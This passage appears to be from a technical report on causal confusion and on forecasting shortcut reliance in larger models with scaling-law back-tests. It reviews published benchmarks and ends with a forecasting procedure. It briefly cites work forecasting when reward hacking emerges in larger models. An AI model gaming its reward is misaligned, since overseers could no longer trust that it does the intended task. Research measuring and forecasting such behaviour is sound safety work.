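Some alignment researchers argue that larger models trained on more data may still rely on shortcuts, because the data may not show what causes what. They call the resulting mistakes *causal confusion*.

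Suppose a model predicts whether a pavement is wet, and its only input is whether people have their umbrellas up. The pavement is wet when the umbrellas are up for rain and dry when they are up for shade. If 80% of the umbrellas in the training data are up for rain, the best prediction is an 80% chance of a wet pavement. In a sunny city where only 20% are up for rain, that prediction is far too high. Adding an equal number of umbrellas from that city to the training data would move the prediction to 50%, which is wrong in both places. A larger model would make the same prediction, because the input doesn't show why the umbrellas are up.

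Mistaking a correlate for a cause matters more when a model acts than when it only predicts. Umbrellas can help predict wet pavement, but an agent can't wet the pavement by handing them out.

One objection, plausible only when the input contains the necessary clues, is that a sufficiently capable model would learn the real causes because they explain varied data best. If the photographs also showed the sky, for example, a larger model might learn to use it where a smaller one had relied on umbrellas.

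Another objection is that training data may become so broad that a model rarely encounters anything unfamiliar. Defenders of the argument reply that a model's own actions can create new situations, and that people will want to use AI for tasks nobody has demonstrated.

Fine-tuning might also correct the confusion. This objection has some support from CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a great deal, and from the examples with true premises that Murray and colleagues added. But in both cases the researchers already knew which cue to separate from the intended one. Correcting a model after deployment could also be too slow if the model's actions quickly changed its surroundings.

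## Tests of forecasts on held-out larger models

A back-test is the most direct evidence about a forecasting method because it repeats the real task with a known answer. A good fit to models already seen is much weaker evidence, because researchers choose a curve's constants to match those models' results. Adding constants can only improve the fit, whether or not the curve describes any other model.

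### Three curves through four points

Suppose a developer has measured shortcut reliance in four models and wants a forecast for one with 100 billion parameters. If *k* is the number of tenfold steps above 1 million parameters, three curves fit the measurements well:

- a straight line, 42 + 6*k*
- a quadratic, 40 + 12*k* − 2*k*²
- a curve that levels off, 60 − 20 · 0.47^*k*

| Parameters | Measured reliance | Straight line | Quadratic | Levelling off |
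|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 million | 50% | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 million | 56% | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| 1 billion | 58% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| 100 billion | unknown | 72% | 50% | 60% |

The straight line misses every data point by 2 percentage points, and the quadratic fits exactly. But with 200 test cases per model, each measurement has a sampling error of about √(0.5 · 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the data are too noisy to distinguish the two.

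One way to measure the bend is to add the two outer values and subtract the two middle ones, which gives 40 + 58 − 50 − 56 = −8. A straight line would give zero. The sampling error of this figure is about 7 points, so a bend of 8 could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 test cases per model, the error would fall to about 2 points, and the bend would be clear for these models. If seeds also made reliance vary by 12 points, as in McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs, the developer would need about 36 runs per size to bring the error down to 4 points.

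A back-test on these four models wouldn't settle the matter either. A line fitted to the three smallest models forecasts 65% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 7 points too high, while a quadratic forecasts the correct value of 58%. But sampling error alone would typically put the line's forecast off by about 6 points and the quadratic's by about 16, so the quadratic's success is mostly luck. Even if the true curve were quadratic, the forecast of 50% at 100 billion parameters would have a sampling error of 20 points.

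### How many benchmarks follow a smooth trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often benchmark scores follow a curve that someone could reasonably extrapolate. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models and plotted performance against validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

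- inverse
- nonmonotonic, where the trend changes direction
- noisy, where performance improves but the points scatter widely
- trendless
- breakthrough, where performance stays flat and then rises steeply

The 39% figure comes from classifying curves across models that were already trained, so it is not a forecasting success rate. Some of the 18 smooth curves could bend at larger model sizes, and some of the breakthrough tasks might be predictable with an S-shaped curve instead of the simpler form the researchers looked for.

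The choice of validation text also affected how training collections compared. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, models trained on two text collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but one collection appeared much better than the other when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection appeared better.

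Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and presented three whose trends clearly differed. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both groups' results, but the shape of the trend and the scatter differed. A developer therefore can't assume that a smooth trend published by another laboratory will appear in their own models.

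### Back-tests of general performance

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) ran a back-test on 77 public models from many families. They reduced each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks to three numbers, which kept about 97% of the variation between models, and fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from these numbers.

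"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted its curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and tested them on 30 models trained with more. The curves were also published in advance and later checked against 20 newly released models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the curves forecast the stronger models' performance accurately, with a much lower mean squared error than curves based on training compute. In a separate test, a curve fitted to weaker assistants accurately forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent.

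These forecasts use the large model's own benchmark scores, so before training, as with accuracy on the line, a developer would first have to forecast those scores. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family, the three numbers change roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, *C*. Substituting this into their curve gives

performance = σ(*w* · log *C* + *b*)

where σ is the S-shaped function and *w* and *b* are constants for the family. Like a power law, this expression never changes direction, so for a family that follows the pattern, the method cannot forecast U-shaped scaling, however well it handles a sudden improvement.

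Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can change direction. With one bend, it is

*y* = *a* + *b* · *x*^(−*c*₀) · (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*)

where *x* is the quantity that grows, such as model size, and *y* is the error. The bend is at *d*, *f* sets how gradual it is, and *c*₁ sets how much the slope changes. If *c*₁ has the opposite sign to *c*₀ and is larger, the curve turns round. Each further bend adds another factor of the same kind and three more constants.

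They compared this formula with four simpler ones on 72 image-classification curves and 20 language curves, fitting each to results from smaller training sets and forecasting performance with larger ones. Theirs gave the most accurate forecast on 69% of the image curves and 75% of the language curves. For one large network on ImageNet, the formula's forecasts were typically off by about 0.7% of the true error rate, compared with 14% for a plain power law. But for another network on Caltech101, a smaller set of photographs, the formula's forecasts were off by about 21%, compared with 9% for the power law.

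That comparison varied the amount of training data, not model size. In a test across sizes, Caballero and colleagues fitted results from seven GPT-3 models and forecast those of the largest, which was more than ten times the size of the next largest. The forecasts were accurate on the tasks shown, but these were chosen as examples where seven models were enough. They write that on many other tasks, results varied so much between seeds that a forecast would need considerably more than seven points.

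They also found that results from well below a sharp bend in the curve were not enough to forecast the bend, and that more seeds would not fix this. When they trained small transformers on four-digit addition, the curve bent sharply at about 415 training examples. Even after averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, they needed results from training on at least 720 examples to forecast the rest of the curve. In a noiseless simulation, they still needed results from at least 415, roughly where the bend occurs.

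A one-bend curve has six constants, and the four models in the invented example are too few to determine them. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that extrapolations from even these flexible formulas are inherently uncertain, which is a reason to report a range of forecasts instead of the single best-fitting curve.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, made the forecasts with a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on data from 144 training runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network forecasts accuracy over the last 80% of training from the accuracy during the first 20% and the probabilities that the language model gives to individual words in a sample of text.

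The researchers tested the predictor on new runs of models with up to 12 billion parameters, 12 times the largest size in its training data. Across all the tests, which also included small models, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The curves had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave them the true validation loss at each later point. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of familiar models.

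The network also forecasts a range that should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. This makes the method useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one, because it needs the first fifth of training. Hu and colleagues did not test it on conflict cases, where a late change could be a particular problem. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the intended feature can overtake the shortcut long after the shortcut becomes dominant.

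*ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts of pretraining loss. It fits formulas to language models trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations and forecasts the lowest loss at 20 times that compute. It does the same for CLIP models. No combination of a formula and a method for choosing the small runs was the most accurate for both kinds of model. One method also failed to predict the best size for the CLIP models because it estimated compute with a rule suited to language models.

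To save compute, *ScAn-Bench* uses a statistical model, trained on about a thousand real runs of each kind, to estimate the loss of any other run. The larger-scale losses used to score forecasts are therefore estimates too. When the researchers checked such estimates on language-model runs left out of training, the median error was 0.01 but the average was 0.08, so a few estimates were far off. Small differences between forecasting methods on this benchmark may not be real.

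None of these four back-tests measured shortcut reliance on its own. Ruan and colleagues forecast task performance, as did Hu and colleagues, and *ScAn-Bench* covers loss. Caballero and colleagues included some OOD results, for example in robotics, but OOD performance can change for many reasons besides shortcut reliance. Deng and colleagues came closer, because they forecast when a particular unwanted behaviour, reward hacking, would begin in a larger model.

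### Predicting accuracy on conflict cases

*ODP-Bench* includes conflict cases, but it tests predictions about finished models rather than forecasts for larger ones. It compares ten methods that score how well each model will do on unlabelled OOD data, and measures the Spearman correlation between these scores and the models' true accuracies.

Four of the methods show the range of results. The confidence method counts how many of a model's answers exceed a confidence threshold. The agreement method is based on agreement on the line, like ALine. The invariance method checks whether slight changes to the image change a model's answers. The label-mix method compares the mix of a model's answers with the mix of correct labels in the ID data.

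| Method | Rebuilt ImageNet | Waterbirds on land | Blond men | Chest X-rays of ill women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Agreement | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
| Invariance | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.79 |
| Label mix | 0.36 | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.79 |
| Average of all ten | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.25 |

The waterbirds and the blond men are conflict cases with two possible answers, so methods that ranked models almost perfectly on the rebuilt ImageNet ranked them poorly by shortcut reliance. The researchers suggest that the models are confidently wrong on such cases, which would mislead any method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy.

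This probably isn't the full explanation for the label-mix method. Within each of the last three test sets, every picture has the same correct label. A perfect classifier would always give that label, so the method would give it the worst score because its answers wouldn't match the mix of labels in the ID data. This alone could explain the strong reversals.

For the other three methods in the table, there is better evidence that the shortcut is responsible. The researchers tested them, along with two others, on single classes of pictures from PACS, which also had only one correct label per test set but no strong shortcut. The average correlation across the five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class.

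They also used PACS to compare ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a larger transformer. Most methods ranked the transformers less well, though the confidence method did not. They conclude that larger models are generally harder to predict. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one dataset and two architectures that differ in design as well as size.

### Weak models that look robust

A back-test can also go wrong because of *floor effects*, which occur when a model's score is already so low that a harder test can hardly reduce it. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a small and a large model have these accuracies:

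| Model | Cue absent | Conflict cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 52% | 50% | 2 points |
| Large | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

Without the misleading cue, the small model scored only 2 points above chance, and the cue erased that whole margin. The large model scored 45 points above chance and lost 20 points, or 44% of its margin. A trend in the raw drop would therefore suggest that reliance on the cue grows with model size, while a trend in the share of the margin lost would suggest that it shrinks.

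Neither conclusion is safe, because the small model's 2-point lead over guessing could be sampling error. Like the smallest Gemma model, this model is better left out of the fit. Including it could make a bad method pass its back-test if reliance kept rising among the larger models for an unrelated reason.

### A procedure for forecasting shortcut reliance

The evidence suggests the following procedure. Each step addresses a failure that researchers have found or that follows from the examples above, but none of the studies described here tested the steps together.

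1. Build a conflict set for each suspected shortcut, and a matching set of cases without the cue. About 2,000 conflict cases keep the sampling error near 1 point.
2. Train every model with the recipe planned for the large one, including its pretraining data and fine-tuning method. Use the same prompts and answer format in every test.
3. Train several seeds at each size. If the runs split into a group that follows the shortcut and a group that doesn't, forecast the share of runs in each group instead of the average.
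4. Leave out sizes at which models do little better than guessing when the cue is absent.
5. Fit rival curves to the smallest remaining models, including one that keeps going in the same direction, one that levels off and one that turns round. Fitting them on the probit scale keeps the forecasts between 0% and 100%.
6. Use somewhat larger models to choose between the curves, as Caballero and colleagues suggest for deciding how many bends to allow. Keep the largest models for a final test, and don't adjust the curves after seeing the result.
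7. Repeat the analysis for separate subsets, such as different kinds of conflict case or different groups of people. OODSelect found large subsets on which better models did worse, even though the overall trend was positive.
8. Refit the curves that passed to all the usable models, and report the range of their forecasts, with allowance for sampling error and differences between seeds.

The final test should cover as large a jump in size as the real forecast. If the planned model is 100 times the size of the largest existing one, the held-out models should be about 100 times the size of the largest used for fitting. Few developers will have models with a wide enough range of sizes for this, and a test over a tenfold jump is weaker evidence that a forecast will hold over a hundredfold one.

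A developer should give no forecast in any of these cases:

- There are too few usable sizes to fit the rival curves and still hold some models out.
- Every curve misses the held-out models by more than sampling error and seed variation can explain.
- The curves that pass would lead to different decisions about the large model.
- The large model will probably cross a threshold that none of the small ones crossed, such as fitting every training case.

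Even when none of these cases applies, a forecast can miss a sharp change in shortcut reliance at sizes beyond the largest model tested. The developer should therefore also measure reliance at checkpoints while the large model trains, when there is still time to stop or change the run.

The invented family of four models does not qualify for a forecast. If the developer would accept reliance of up to 55% at 100 billion parameters, the quadratic's forecast of 50% would support going ahead, but the other two curves' forecasts of 60% and 72% would not. Adding a fifth model with 10 billion parameters would only partly help. The straight line forecasts 66% for that model, the levelling-off curve 59% and the quadratic 56%. With 2,000 test cases per model and little variation between seeds, the developer could probably rule out the straight line, but might still be unable to tell whether reliance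 would level off or start to fall, because the other two forecasts are only 3 percentage points apart.
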